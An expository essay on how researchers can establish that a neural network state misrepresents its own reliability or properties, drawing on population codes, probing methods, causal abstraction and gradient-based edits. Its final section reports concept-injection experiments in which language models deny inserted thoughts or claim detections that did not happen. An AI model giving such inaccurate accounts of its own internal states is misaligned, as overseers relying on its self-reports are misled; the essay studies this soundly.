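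Researchers can easily make claims about reliability trivially accurate by accident. *Learning to Estimate Dynamical State with Probabilistic Population Codes* defines the reliability of a stimulus's location as the inverse variance of a probability distribution over the stimulus, given the neurons' activity. This definition is reasonable for modelling how a brain weighs evidence, but if a researcher calculates both the claimed and the actual reliability from that distribution, the two cannot differ.

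Hong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference*, distinguished participants' actual uncertainty from the uncertainty they used in their judgments. Thirteen participants located sounds and flashes, judged which came first, and said whether the two had a common source. The actual uncertainty was the scatter in a participant's perceptions of the same stimulus. The uncertainty the participant used affected other results, such as how far a flash shifted the apparent location of a sound.

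| What participants judged | Uncertainty they used (median) | Actual uncertainty (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of sound relative to flash | 74.93 ms | 157.68 ms |
| Location of a sound alone | 1.46° | 5.45° |
| Location of a sound with a flash | 7.18° | 15.58° |

People acted as if their hearing were more than twice as precise as it was. Both columns come from fitting one mathematical model to each person's behaviour, and in such models different quantities can often explain the same response. Hong and colleagues fitted all the tasks jointly to limit this ambiguity. The model also kept the uncertainty that each person used constant across trials, so the mismatch does not show that any momentary state misrepresented itself.

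### An estimate and its reliability in one pattern

A momentary state can misrepresent its own reliability only if the activity pattern itself indicates that reliability, in a way that can change from trial to trial. In *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes* (2006), Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed a way for a group of neurons to do this, called a *probabilistic population code*. Each neuron responds most to its preferred value of a stimulus. The most active neurons indicate the estimate of the stimulus, and the overall level of activity indicates how reliable that estimate is.

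Suppose five neurons prefer motion in the directions 10°, 20°, 30°, 40° and 50°, and on one trial they fire 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 times. The estimate is the average of the preferred directions, weighted by the number of spikes, which is 30°. In a simple version of the code, each spike works like an independent measurement of the direction. If single measurements have a variance of 100, the average of n of them has a variance of 100/n. The later layers therefore read the claimed variance as

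> c(h) = 100 / (total number of spikes)

Here there are ten spikes, so the claimed variance is 10, or a typical error of about 3.2°. In normal operation, a clearer stimulus might produce twenty spikes. The claimed and actual variance would then both fall to 5, because the estimate would use twice as many measurements. The two values vary together, as the error condition requires.

Suppose that something doubles each neuron's activity after it has responded, making the pattern (2, 4, 8, 4, 2). The estimate is still 30°, but the total is now 20, so the claimed variance is 5. The doubling adds no new measurements and only counts each of the original ten twice. The estimate on every trial is the same as it would have been without the doubling, so the actual variance is still 10. The claimed and actual variances differ by 5, which exceeds the tolerance of 2, so the state misrepresents its reliability.

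This error would affect what the network does next. Suppose later layers combine the estimate with an independent one whose variance is 10 and is represented correctly. The two estimates are equally reliable, so they should get equal weight. But the later layers weight each estimate by the inverse of its represented variance, so the doubled pattern gets two-thirds of the weight. The combined estimate then has a variance of 5.6 instead of 5, while the network treats it as 3.3.

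Neuroscientists disagree about whether overall activity is the right property to read. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* proposes that the brain represents uncertainty by how much the gain fluctuates rather than by its level. Dehaene, Coen-Cagli and Pouget (2021), in *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits*, built a model of how barn owls locate sounds and compared several single features of the activity with the uncertainty of an ideal observer. The features tracked the average uncertainty across conditions, but none gave an accurate estimate on individual trials, which required the pattern across the whole population. A researcher who read only the total activity might therefore report errors caused by the crude reading.

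Networks can also learn such codes without anyone designing them. Orhan and Ma (2016), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained ordinary artificial networks on nine perceptual tasks, using only feedback about errors. The networks made near-optimal use of uncertain evidence and developed a code based on sparsity. In such a network, an intrinsic property of the state represents a statistical one.

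Something close to the doubling case happens in networks that classify images. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) trained three types of network, with 25 copies of each, to judge which way striped patterns were tilted. The sign of a network's final output determines its choice, and the sigmoid function converts the size of the output into a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Doubling every output would therefore raise confidence without changing any choices. For example, an output of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, and an output of 2 gives 0.88.

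Shekhar and Rahnev raised the contrast of the images, which makes the task easier, and the noise or variability, which makes it harder, so that accuracy stayed at about 70 per cent. Confidence still rose, and its average was above 0.9 in most cases. The outputs for the two tilts had become further apart and more variable, so more of them were extreme. The effect persisted after the researchers recalibrated the confidence scores.

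If the target property is the probability that the choice is correct, and the claim is the value given by the sigmoid formula, these networks were typically wrong by more than 0.2. But the researchers' formula produced the confidence, and the networks had no later layers that used it. The population code example, by contrast, assumes a downstream system that acts on the claimed reliability.

### Does reliability belong to the state?

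A state that is wrong about its reliability may not be wrong about *itself*. The doubled pattern (2, 4, 8, 4, 2) could also occur normally, in response to a clear stimulus, and its variance would then really be 5. Reliability is therefore not an intrinsic property of the pattern, and t(h) again depends on more than h.

A property can qualify even if a state has it because of its relations to other things, since a claim about that property is still a claim about the state. For example, whether a banknote is genuine depends on who printed it, not on how it looks, but a forgery with "genuine" printed on it still carries a false claim about itself.

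Deciding which occasions to count is harder. Suppose half the trials use a clear stimulus, with an actual variance of 5, and half use a dim one, with a variance of 10. If each state represents the correct variance for its own kind of trial, every representation is accurate. But if the researcher pools the trials, the variance is 7.5, and with a tolerance of 2 every representation looks wrong. The problem remains even with identical settings, because the uncertainty in Dehaene and colleagues' model still changes from trial to trial. The researcher has to choose the set of occasions before looking at the results and be able to explain why the later layers' use of the representation concerns that set.

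The word "uncertainty" also causes confusion. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2022) describes uncertainty as a property of an observer's belief about the world. It depends on the model of the world the observer assumes, which may be false, so it is a less suitable target for a self-representing state than it sounds. An observer with a false model might have a very narrow range of belief, and a state that registered that range would be correct. The doubled pattern is wrong only if the target is how much the estimates actually scatter.

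The most serious objection is that the claim may be about the world rather than the state. A forecast of "30 degrees tomorrow, give or take 3" is about the weather. In the same way, a population code may represent only that the motion is probably within a few degrees of 30°. Doubling the activity would then make the network overconfident about the motion, but the network would not have misrepresented itself. The weight later layers give the estimate can't show which interpretation is right, because both predict the same weights.

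A signal that tracked the reliability of different kinds of estimate would be a better candidate. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sorted objects by shape on some trials and by colour on others. The same brain activity tracked their uncertainty in both cases, but only about the feature relevant to the task. Such a signal is hard to interpret as a claim about shape or colour. But it may be located away from the estimate it concerns, in which case it would resemble the separate thought in Rosenthal's theory more than a state that represents itself. A researcher could treat the signal and the estimate as parts of a single state, but would need a reason to do so.

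## Fixing what the state says before testing it

When a researcher reports that a state is wrong about itself, a critic can reply that the state is right about something else. For example, the toy network counts its non-zero entries by adding 1 to the sum of the first four. This works for inputs of 0 and 1, but an input of 3 produces the state (3, 0, 0, 0, 4), where the fifth entry gives a count of 4 although only two entries are non-zero. The critic can say that the fifth entry correctly represents the sum of the first four plus 1, rather than a count.

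Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, and Joan's "cat or small fox" is another example. An online dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, applies the problem to research on what activations represent. Suppose a pattern of activation usually occurs when a network processes a picture of a horse, but also occurs for some pictures of cows at night. A researcher looking for correlations would find that the pattern correlates with "horse, or cow at night", and if that is what the pattern represents, it is never wrong.

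If the claim is meant to be about the state itself, a critic can also object that the number describes the input or an earlier state instead. For example, when a language model reports that someone has inserted a concept into its activations, the report may reflect only a prompt that led it to expect an insertion.

This is why the researcher has to fix the reading before the test, on grounds that don't depend on how it comes out.

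### Task, format and use

Many people see faces in electrical outlets. Baker and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that an outlet and a real face produce the same activity in the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces, although recordings show some differences. On that assumption, the activity is a reliable sign of "a face or a face-like object", and the information it carries doesn't make it wrong about the outlet. The standard for error has to come from something else, which could be the system's task, the format in which a reader could extract the information, or the way the rest of the system uses it.

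To apply these standards to the counting network, suppose its later layers have to copy every non-zero entry into a memory, one per step, and the fifth entry sets the number of steps. The state (3, 0, 0, 0, 4) produces four steps, but only two of its entries are non-zero, so the last two steps have nothing left to copy.

If the face area's task is to help identify other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. Similarly, if the network's task is to copy everything without wasting steps, the count is what matters and 4 is wrong. But the verdict depends on how the researcher describes the task. If the task is only to avoid losing an entry, a count that is too high does no harm. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about animals, which may do better with a predator detector that gives many false alarms, since running when there is no predator does less harm than failing to run when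 there is one. They add that when researchers disagree about the task, this approach cannot settle the matter.

The network's training might settle what a state represents. The dialogue compares activations to the heart, which evolution selected for pumping blood and not for the noise it makes. A pattern would then represent horses if training had shaped it to respond to horses, even if it sometimes responds to a cow. Engineers know more about what they trained a network to do than biologists know about what a frog evolved to do. However, Harding (2023) observes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and that people then use them for tasks nobody trained them on. It is also hard for a pattern to meet this standard when it is supposed to represent something about itself, because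 training gives a pattern the function of tracking one of its own properties only if doing so improved the network's performance. If nobody inserted activations during training, no pattern can have acquired the function of marking inserted ones.

The format standard is based on what a simple reader could extract from the state. A common choice of reader is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the state by a fixed weight and adds the results, perhaps with a constant. The patterns for faces and outlets might differ in a way that a linear probe can't fully separate. Baker and colleagues suggest treating the mistakes of the best such probe as misrepresentations.

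This standard works badly for the counting network. Suppose a researcher trains linear probes to predict the number of non-zero entries, using only states from normal running. One probe might learn to read off the fifth entry, and another might learn to add the first four entries and 1. Both are right on every training state because the network makes those two numbers equal. If the researcher then changes a state by hand to (1, 0, 0, 0, 3), the first probe incorrectly gives 3, while the second correctly gives 2. Both numbers are equally easy to read from the state, so its format does not determine which one it represents as the count.

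The researcher can decide between the two probes by testing which entries the later layers use. Changing only the fifth entry changes the number of steps, while changing only the others does not, so the later layers are using the fifth entry. This fits Baker and colleagues' description of a hand that closes on empty air, where the error lies in whichever internal state had the effect that a real object would normally have had.

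But knowing what a state does is not enough to know what it represents. Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the strike, yet philosophers still disagree about whether the activity represents food or small moving things. The fifth entry is similarly ambiguous. It might mean that there are four non-zero entries, or it might be an instruction to take four steps, in which case it could not be false.

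A second use of the fifth entry would help fix what it represents. Suppose another part of the network calculates the average of the non-zero entries by dividing the total of the list by the fifth entry. For (1, 0, 0, 0, 2), this gives 3/2, which is correct. For (3, 0, 0, 0, 4), it gives 7/4, when the correct average is 7/2. A count is useful for both jobs, but neither an instruction to take four steps nor the total of the other entries plus one would be useful for calculating an average. The critic can still invent a description that covers both jobs, but would have to explain separately why each uses the number as it does.

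The researcher must also specify whose use of the state determines what it represents. Baker and colleagues note that engineers can use the electrical activity of someone's brain as a login signature, regardless of what it represents in the brain. A probe can likewise give a network's activity a meaning that it has only for the researcher. The researcher should therefore interpret the state by how the network's own later layers normally use it. If someone rewired those layers to take one step too many, (1, 0, 0, 0, 2) would produce three steps, but it would be odd to call the state wrong. Baker and colleagues call such cases *misuse* and count them as a kind of misrepresentation, which is reasonable for explaining a system's mistakes but too broad for testing whether a state is wrong about itself.

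### Must the network be able to notice the error?

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, set a stricter standard. They object that a state's evolutionary or training history lies outside the system and plays no part in how it works now. On their view, a state is supposed to indicate something only if the system itself can detect when the state is wrong. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake expects it to be able to move and bite, and can discover the mistake when it turns out to be a rope. By contrast, an image classifier might label a young face with painted wrinkles "old". They say the network makes no mistake by its own standard, because it had learned to detect only wrinkles, and the wrinkles were there.

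A commenter on the dialogue reaches a similar position by considering what the network predicts. Responding to a cow at night with the "horse" pattern is a mistake if the network then confidently predicts that a flashlight will reveal a horse. If its prediction is evenly split between a horse and a cow, the pattern may mean "horse, or cow at night."

The counting network as described cannot detect its own errors. One could add a unit that compares the fifth entry with the number of entries the later layers found. After (3, 0, 0, 0, 4), it would register a difference of two. If the network used that difference to adjust the fifth entry, the critic would struggle to argue that 4 had been correct all along, because the network would be treating it as an error.

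A network's ability to detect its own errors would be good evidence that its states can misrepresent, but it seems too much to require. A stuck fuel gauge can't detect that it is stuck, yet on Dretske's account it still misrepresents the fuel level. The requirement would also rule out every network that makes a single pass and never checks its results. A comparison unit can also fail, causing the network to treat a correct count as an error.

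### Harding's three criteria

Harding turns ideas of this kind into tests for language models. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if the pattern carries *information* about the property, the system *uses* that information to perform a task, and a particular state could in principle *misrepresent* the property. She regards these three criteria as building blocks that different theories can adapt, not as a strict definition.

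In Harding's example, an engineer adapts BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it treated "waltzes" as a verb. Testing that explanation requires knowing what BERT's later layers take the state to represent, but those layers don't label words as nouns or verbs. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for them. A suitable probe has to predict the property successfully on examples outside its training set, and its calculation has to resemble one that the later layers could do. If those layers can only do linear calculations, for example, a non-linear probe is unsuitable.

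A successful probe satisfies the information criterion. To test for use, the researcher edits the state so that every suitable probe becomes less certain about the property while the state's other properties stay the same, then checks whether the output gets worse. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher edits the state so that the probes' predictions move towards the truth, then checks whether the output gets better.

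The last test needs a measure of how far a probe's answer is from the truth. Harding uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, q and p, over the same labels:

> D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) ln[q(z)/p(z)]

The sum is over the labels z, and the divergence is zero if q and p are identical. When q gives one label a probability of 1, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that p gives that label. That is the case here, because "waltzes" is certainly a noun.

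Let g be a probe, h the original state and a(h) the edited state. An edit satisfies the *modify* condition for a target q if, for every suitable probe,

> D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h))

Suppose a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.2, and the edit raises it to 0.7. The divergence falls from 1.61 to 0.36, so the edit passes for that probe. Harding calls such an edit a *correct* intervention if the target is the true label and the edit leaves other properties unchanged.

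The second requirement is the *control* condition. For every other property, the divergence between its probes' answers before and after the edit should be close to zero. If a probe for whether "waltzes" is plural moves only from 0.90 to 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002. Without this condition, an edit might improve the output by changing something unrelated to parts of speech.

Finally, the researcher runs the later layers on the edited state. If BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability, the original state misrepresented the word. If the probe were just inaccurate, there would be no reason to expect that correcting its answer would improve BERT's.

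Nobody can try every suitable probe or control for every property. Harding recommends training several probes, choosing which other properties to control for based on the explanations under consideration, and comparing the edit's side effects with those of random edits of the same size. If two properties are so closely correlated that no edit can change one without the other, she accepts that there may be no fact about which one the state represents, in which case the critic's redescription is as good as the researcher's description.

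Better output is also a flawed test, because two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose BERT treats a noun as a verb in a sentence that is ungrammatical for some other reason, which it fails to detect. It correctly rejects the sentence, and correcting the first mistake would make it accept the sentence. On the 2023 definition, the state therefore did not misrepresent the noun. In a revised version of the paper, Harding allows for such cases by saying that an incorrect representation leads the later layers to process the input as though it had a label it lacks, which typically, but not always, makes the output worse. The revised account is better because it places the error in how the later layers process the state and treats worse output only as evidence of that error.

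### When correcting the state changes the truth

In Harding's test, the researcher edits BERT's activations, but the true label stays fixed because "waltzes" is a noun regardless of the edit. If the property being tested belongs to the state itself, editing the state can change the true label too.

In the earlier example, the list is (3, 4, 0, 6), and later layers treat the fourth number as 12/13 of the length of the whole list, which implies a length of 6.5. Suppose their task is to scale the list to length 1 by dividing it by this implied length. Harding's test would start from the actual length, 7.81, and look for an edit that moves the implied length towards it. The table compares the original state with three edits.

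| State | Claimed length | Actual length | Length after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0, 6), original | 6.5 | 7.81 | 1.20 |
| (3, 4, 0, 7.21) | 7.81 | 8.77 | 1.12 |
| (3, 4, 0, 12) | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| (1.5, 2, 0, 6) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1 |

Changing the fourth number to 12 makes the state right about itself, but changing it to 7.21 does not. If the target stays fixed at 7.81, however, 7.21 seems to be a perfect correction and 12 seems to make things worse, because 12 moves the claim from 1.31 below the target to 5.19 above it.

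The researcher therefore has to compare each claim with the actual value in the same state. An edit brings the state closer to the truth about itself if

> |c(a(h)) − t(a(h))| < |c(h) − t(h)|

By this measure, the change to 7.21 partially corrects the error, reducing it from 1.31 to 0.96, and the change to 12 corrects it completely. The length after division agrees in both cases.

In the last row of the table, the researcher has left the claim alone and shrunk the rest of the list until the claim came true. For a property of the input, this would be like making BERT right about "waltzes" by putting a verb in the sentence. The first three numbers may carry information about the input, so changing them could easily violate the control condition. It is safer to edit only the claim. Even then, the control condition can't apply to every other property, because raising the fourth number from 6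 to 12 also changes the list's total and its largest entry. The researcher has to say in advance which properties must stay the same, such as the first three numbers.

Harding's other two criteria also need changes. Every state carries information about its own length, so the researcher should replace the information criterion with the requirement that the claim vary with the property in normal running. No edit can remove the information a state carries about its length, so to test use, the researcher can remove only the claim, for example by replacing the fourth number with its average over many runs.

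As a shortcut, researchers often replace the state a language model produces for one input with the state it produces for another. Harding points out that this works as a correction only if the second state represents the property correctly, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out. If the property is intrinsic to the state, such as its length, replacing the whole state doesn't help, because the new state has its own length and represents it as accurately or inaccurately as it did before the swap. The researcher would have to transplant only the representation of the length.

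These changes matter less for historical properties, such as whether a state was computed or inserted. If a researcher inserts a state and then edits the part that represents it as "computed", the state was still inserted. But suppose the network computed a state that misrepresents itself as "inserted". If "inserted" covers any interference by a researcher, correcting the error would make "inserted" true of that state. The definition has to specify whether the test's own edits count.

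### An error as a near miss

Geiger and colleagues study error in terms of the algorithm a network carries out. A network implements an algorithm if its parts can be mapped to the algorithm's steps so that changing a part and changing the corresponding step have matching effects. This is called *causal abstraction*, because the algorithm leaves out details of the network but keeps its pattern of cause and effect. In their thirteen-unit network, for example, the first half of the first middle layer corresponds to a step that checks whether the first two inputs match.

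Suppose another network follows the same algorithm almost perfectly. For one pair of inputs that differ, the part that compares them enters the state it normally enters when inputs match, and the network gives the wrong answer. Under this algorithm, the state can naturally be described as misrepresenting the inputs as matching. Under a second algorithm, which checks whether the inputs match but treats this pair as matching, the state is correct, and this algorithm fits the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the possibility of misrepresentation seems to depend on sometimes preferring an algorithm that fits less well.

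One reason they give for doing so is that the larger system might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. Another is that the simpler algorithm may better predict what happens with new inputs. For example, a child who has grasped sameness in general and can tell whether two faces have the same expression should also be able to tell whether two arrows point the same way. Adding a special exception for one pair of faces to the algorithm doesn't improve that prediction.

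In the counting network, however, the researcher's description, "count the non-zero entries", is about as simple as the critic's, "add the other four entries and 1". The critic's also describes how the network calculates the fifth entry for every input, including 3. The only evidence for a count is what the later layers do with the number. A better test would use a network that had learned to write the correct count for inputs of many sizes and went wrong on only a few. The critic would then need a list of exceptions, which would grow with every new error.

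The mapping also needs limits. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which shows that if any mapping is allowed, every network implements every algorithm under modest conditions: the network must solve the task, be large enough, and lose almost no information in its layers. A researcher free to use any mapping could therefore choose an algorithm that makes a state right or one that makes it wrong. In practice, the required mappings are so complicated that Sutter and colleagues could not train even multi-layered neural networks to learn them.

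Many researchers allow only linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues report that such mappings have helped predict how language models handle new versions of a task. But the restriction can also make researchers miss something the state represents, since some small networks store sequences of symbols non-linearly. Either choice is defensible if researchers make it before the test and then check the mapping on inputs they didn't use to find it.

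### Does a representation have to be able to err?

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's third criterion and proposes four conditions, none of which mentions error. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behavior. The paper presents these conditions as together sufficient for representation, without saying that all of them are necessary.

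The paper's main argument is that an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. Someone whose map is correct only about the highways will do fine as long as they stay on them. Representation and misrepresentation therefore don't explain success and failure on their own, and the paper's conclusion is that a list of criteria can leave misrepresentation out.

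The maps, like the student's two mistakes, show that a researcher should not equate error with bad output. But they don't show that something could represent without being able to err, because the map with the wrong side streets misrepresents them, and the accurate map would be wrong if the city moved a road.

A footnote gives a more direct counterexample to the claim that every representation can misrepresent. Knowledge represents the world, but nobody can know something false, so knowledge cannot misrepresent. One reply is that "knowledge" is a label for beliefs that meet a certain standard. A belief that counts as knowledge could have been false, in which case it would not have counted as knowledge, just as the piece of paper that is a winning lottery ticket could have been a losing one. This reply won't satisfy philosophers who deny that knowledge is a kind of belief.

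Even if the paper is right about representation in general, its conditions are too weak for self-representation. A suitcase's weight affects how its owner walks, but the suitcase does not thereby represent its weight. A label saying "20 kg" does, and it differs from the weight in that it can be wrong. Suppose a network state has activations so large that they swamp everything else the later layers receive. The state carries information about its own size, its size reliably affects what those layers do, and it plays a causal role in the result. It seems to meet all four conditions, although its size merely has effects, as the suitcase's weight does.

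The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from anywhere in the city to anywhere else, so it would be strange to say that it represents Toronto only for one journey. The objection is also good advice for choosing a reading, because a researcher who finds that a number works as a count in copying, averaging and a third task has much better grounds for reading it as a count than one who finds this in copying alone.

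### What to write down

Before the test, the researcher should record the reading, the grounds for it, the error condition and the tolerance. For the counting network, the record might look like this.

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target property | Number of non-zero entries in the whole list of five |
| Claim | The fifth entry, read as a whole number |
| Rival readings | The total of the other four plus one; an instruction to take that many steps |
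| Grounds for the reading | Later layers copy that many entries, and separately divide the list's total by the same number to get an average |
| Normal running | Inputs of 0 or 1, with the original weights in every layer |
| Edits | Change the fifth entry only, keeping it above zero |
| Properties to hold fixed | The first four entries |
| Evidence against the reading | Steps that don't follow the fifth entry, or a later layer that subtracts 1 from it and uses the result as a total |

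The entry on edits keeps the fifth number above zero because changing it to zero would lower the actual count by one. The last entry gives the critic a fair chance. If a later layer subtracted 1 from the fifth number and used the result as a total, that number would serve as a total in one place and a count in others, and (3, 0, 0, 0, 4) would no longer be a clear error.

The researcher should also divide the states into two groups, using one to work out the reading and keeping the other to test it. Suppose the first group contains only inputs of 0 and 1. The researcher commits to reading the fifth entry as a count, and predicts that for an input of (3, 0, 0, 0) the later layers will take two steps too many and get half the correct average. Changing the fifth entry to 2 should then give two steps and an average of 2.5, which is correct for the edited list. If the steps or the average differ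 from the predictions, the researcher has to give up the reading rather than decide afterwards that the fifth entry meant something else.

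## Inducing a false self-description

Once the researcher has recorded an interpretation of what the state claims, they need states that are false under that interpretation. There are four ways to get them: change the property without changing the claim, change the claim without changing the property, run the network in conditions unlike those in which it learned to make the claim, or run it normally and collect the errors that occur.

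### What each procedure can show

In the length example, the state h = (3, 4, 0, 12) starts out describing itself correctly. Later layers read the 12 as meaning that the whole list has a length of 13, which it does.

To change the property while keeping the claim fixed, the researcher can double the 3 and the 4 after the network has written the 12. The list becomes (6, 8, 0, 12), which still claims a length of 13 but has a length of about 15.6. If the researcher doubles the two numbers before the network writes the last one, a network that works properly will write 24, and the claim will still be true. Making both edits is useful because the early one shows whether the claim follows the property, and the late one makes the claim false. If the last number is 12 both times, it probably had nothing to do with length.

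*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes something like the early edit in a language model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to start its answers with randomly chosen words. They then asked it what its first word would be, which it had not been asked in training, and its answers shifted towards the new words. But the first word it tends to use is a tendency of the whole network rather than a property of any one state. The model may also have given the right word only because it started this answer the way it had learned to start the others.

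Changing a state's claim about itself while keeping the property it describes fixed tests whether anything depends on the claim. If later layers produce the same result with a false claim as with a true one, they were not using it. Editing by hand can show that a state can be wrong and that the error has effects, but not that the network would ever make the mistake by itself.

The researcher can induce a false self-description without editing the state by giving the network an input unlike its training examples. Suppose the first two numbers were in the ratio 3 to 4 in every training example. The network could then have learned to write four times the first number, which gives 12 for (3, 4, 0) and 24 for (6, 8, 0). Given (4, 3, 0), it writes 16, which stands for a length of 17.3, but the list (4, 3, 0, 16) has a length of 16.8. The error reveals the shortcut the network learned. However,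 a critic can now say that the last number meant "four times the first" all along. To answer this objection, the researcher needs the evidence about use from the previous section.

Errors during normal operation are the strongest evidence against a theory like Kidd's, which holds that an intact structure guarantees accuracy. They are also the hardest to interpret, because nobody induced them and their cause is unknown. The researcher has to measure the property in a random sample of states, since looking only at runs with bad output would miss errors that didn't make the output worse. If a state turns out to be wrong about the property, the researcher can correct its claim and check whether the output improves, as in Harding's test.

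### Editing the claim edits what it is about

Changing the claim is complicated when a state describes itself, even though the researcher knows which number to edit. That number is part of the list whose length it gives, so editing it can also change the length.

| Edit | State | Claimed length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 0, 12) | 13 | 13 |
| Raise the 12 to 24 | (3, 4, 0, 24) | 26 | 24.5 |
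| Double the 3 and the 4 | (6, 8, 0, 12) | 13 | 15.6 |
| Raise the 12 to 12.5 and shrink the 3 and the 4 | (2.14, 2.86, 0, 12.5) | 13.5 | 13 |

Raising the 12 to 24 increases the claimed length by 13, but it also increases the actual length by 11.5, so the error is only 1.5. If the network's behavior then changes, the researcher can't tell whether the false claim or the greater length caused it. The edit in the last row avoids this problem by shrinking the 3 and the 4 just enough to offset the larger last number, which keeps the actual length the same. If later layers divide this list by its claimed length, the result has a length of 0.96 instead of 1, and the false claim must be the cause.

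To find such an edit, the researcher needs to know how fast each value changes. Suppose the researcher adds small amounts e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ to the four entries. The claim depends only on the last entry, so it changes by (13/12)e₄. The length depends on all four, each in proportion to its size, and changes by about

> (3e₁ + 4e₂ + 0e₃ + 12e₄) / 13

The multipliers in these two expressions are the *gradients* of the claim and the length:

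> ∇c = (0, 0, 0, 13/12)
>
> ∇t = (3/13, 4/13, 0, 12/13)

An edit changes only the claim if 3e₁ + 4e₂ + 12e₄ = 0 and e₄ ≠ 0. For each unit added to the last entry, the researcher can subtract 1.44 from the first and 1.92 from the second, since 3 × 1.44 + 4 × 1.92 = 12. Adding half a unit gives (2.28, 3.04, 0, 12.5), with a length of about 13.06. The length slightly exceeds 13 because the gradient gives only a linear approximation. Reducing the first two entries a little more, to 2.14 and 2.86, brings the length back to 13.

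The general condition is that the gradients must not be parallel, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. If ∇c is k times ∇t, every small edit changes the claim by k times as much as the property, so an edit that leaves the property alone leaves the claim alone too. If the gradients are not parallel, the researcher can take ∇c and remove the part that lies along ∇t:

> d = ∇c − [(∇c · ∇t) / (∇t · ∇t)] ∇t

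The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A small edit in the direction d changes the claim but not the property. For the list, d is (−0.23, −0.31, 0, 0.16), which is proportional to the edit above. Swapping c and t gives a direction that changes only the property.

The claim can still be wrong when the gradients are parallel. If it were always twice the length minus 13, it would be right only at a length of 13, and the gradients would be parallel everywhere. The researcher could produce errors but could never separate the effects of the claim from those of the length. If the claim is the length by definition, the gradients are identical and no edit can produce an error, so the claim's accuracy is again trivial.

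The condition also applies only to small edits. At (0, 0, 0, 12) the gradients are parallel, but changing the first entry from 0 to 5 raises the length from 12 to 13 without changing the claim. Some properties, such as the number of non-zero entries, change in jumps and so have no gradient. For that count, the researcher can instead look for two states that share either the count or the claim but not both, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 3).

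Shrinking the 3 and the 4 works mathematically, but it breaks the rules if the researcher's record says those entries must stay fixed. If only the last entry may change, no edit to it can keep the length the same. Raising the unused third entry can offset a decrease in the last entry, but not an increase. For example, (3, 4, 4.8, 11) has a length of 13 but a self-described length of 11.9. A layer with thousands of entries probably has more entries that can be used this way, but the researcher must check that later layers ignore them.

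### Injected concepts

Nobody has written down c(h) for a large language model in this way. Researchers have mostly treated the model's English answers as its claims, and have looked for ways to change the states those answers describe.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with a procedure called *concept injection*, using models made by his employer, Anthropic. To represent a concept as a list of numbers, he recorded a model's activations just before it replied to a request to talk about a word, and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added these numbers to the activations at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer, and on others he added nothing.

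Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said that it detected something, did so before mentioning the injected word, named the right concept and stayed coherent. Another language model graded the responses. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one.

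Lindsey checked two mundane explanations for the successes. Injection might make the model say yes more often to any question, but it did not do so for unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no. The model might also claim a detection because that was the easiest way to bring up a word it was primed to say, so Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

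Failed detections matter at least as much as successful ones for studying self-misrepresentation. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied in one answer that it had an injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The injection was still running, so the states that produced the denial contained an inserted concept. If the target property is whether a state contains one, the claimed value was no when the actual value was yes.

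We can't assume that every missed injection is a false claim. A model that always answered no would be wrong on every injection trial without tracking anything, like a unit stuck at 12. The difference between 20 per cent and zero shows some tracking, but it doesn't show that any particular "no" came from the process that produced the successes. The model also missed some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others, which suggested to Lindsey that a weak signal didn't explain every miss.

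In one case, with "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, the model corrected itself. It began with a denial, used the word where it made no sense, remarked that this was odd and then reported an injected thought. This looks like the ability to detect its own errors that Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya require, but the model could have corrected itself by reading the word it had just written, as any other reader could.

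The other failures in Lindsey's experiments fit the distinction between empty and partial misrepresentation. Some versions of the models, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, often reported injected thoughts when there were none. One of them most often named "apple" and "elephant". If these reports were claims about the model's state, they were empty. When Lindsey injected random numbers at high strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials and gave words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". This looks like partial misrepresentation, because there was an injection and the model seems to have misdescribed it, but nobody knows what these numbers represent in the model, if anything, so there is no actual value to compare with "Pennsylvania".

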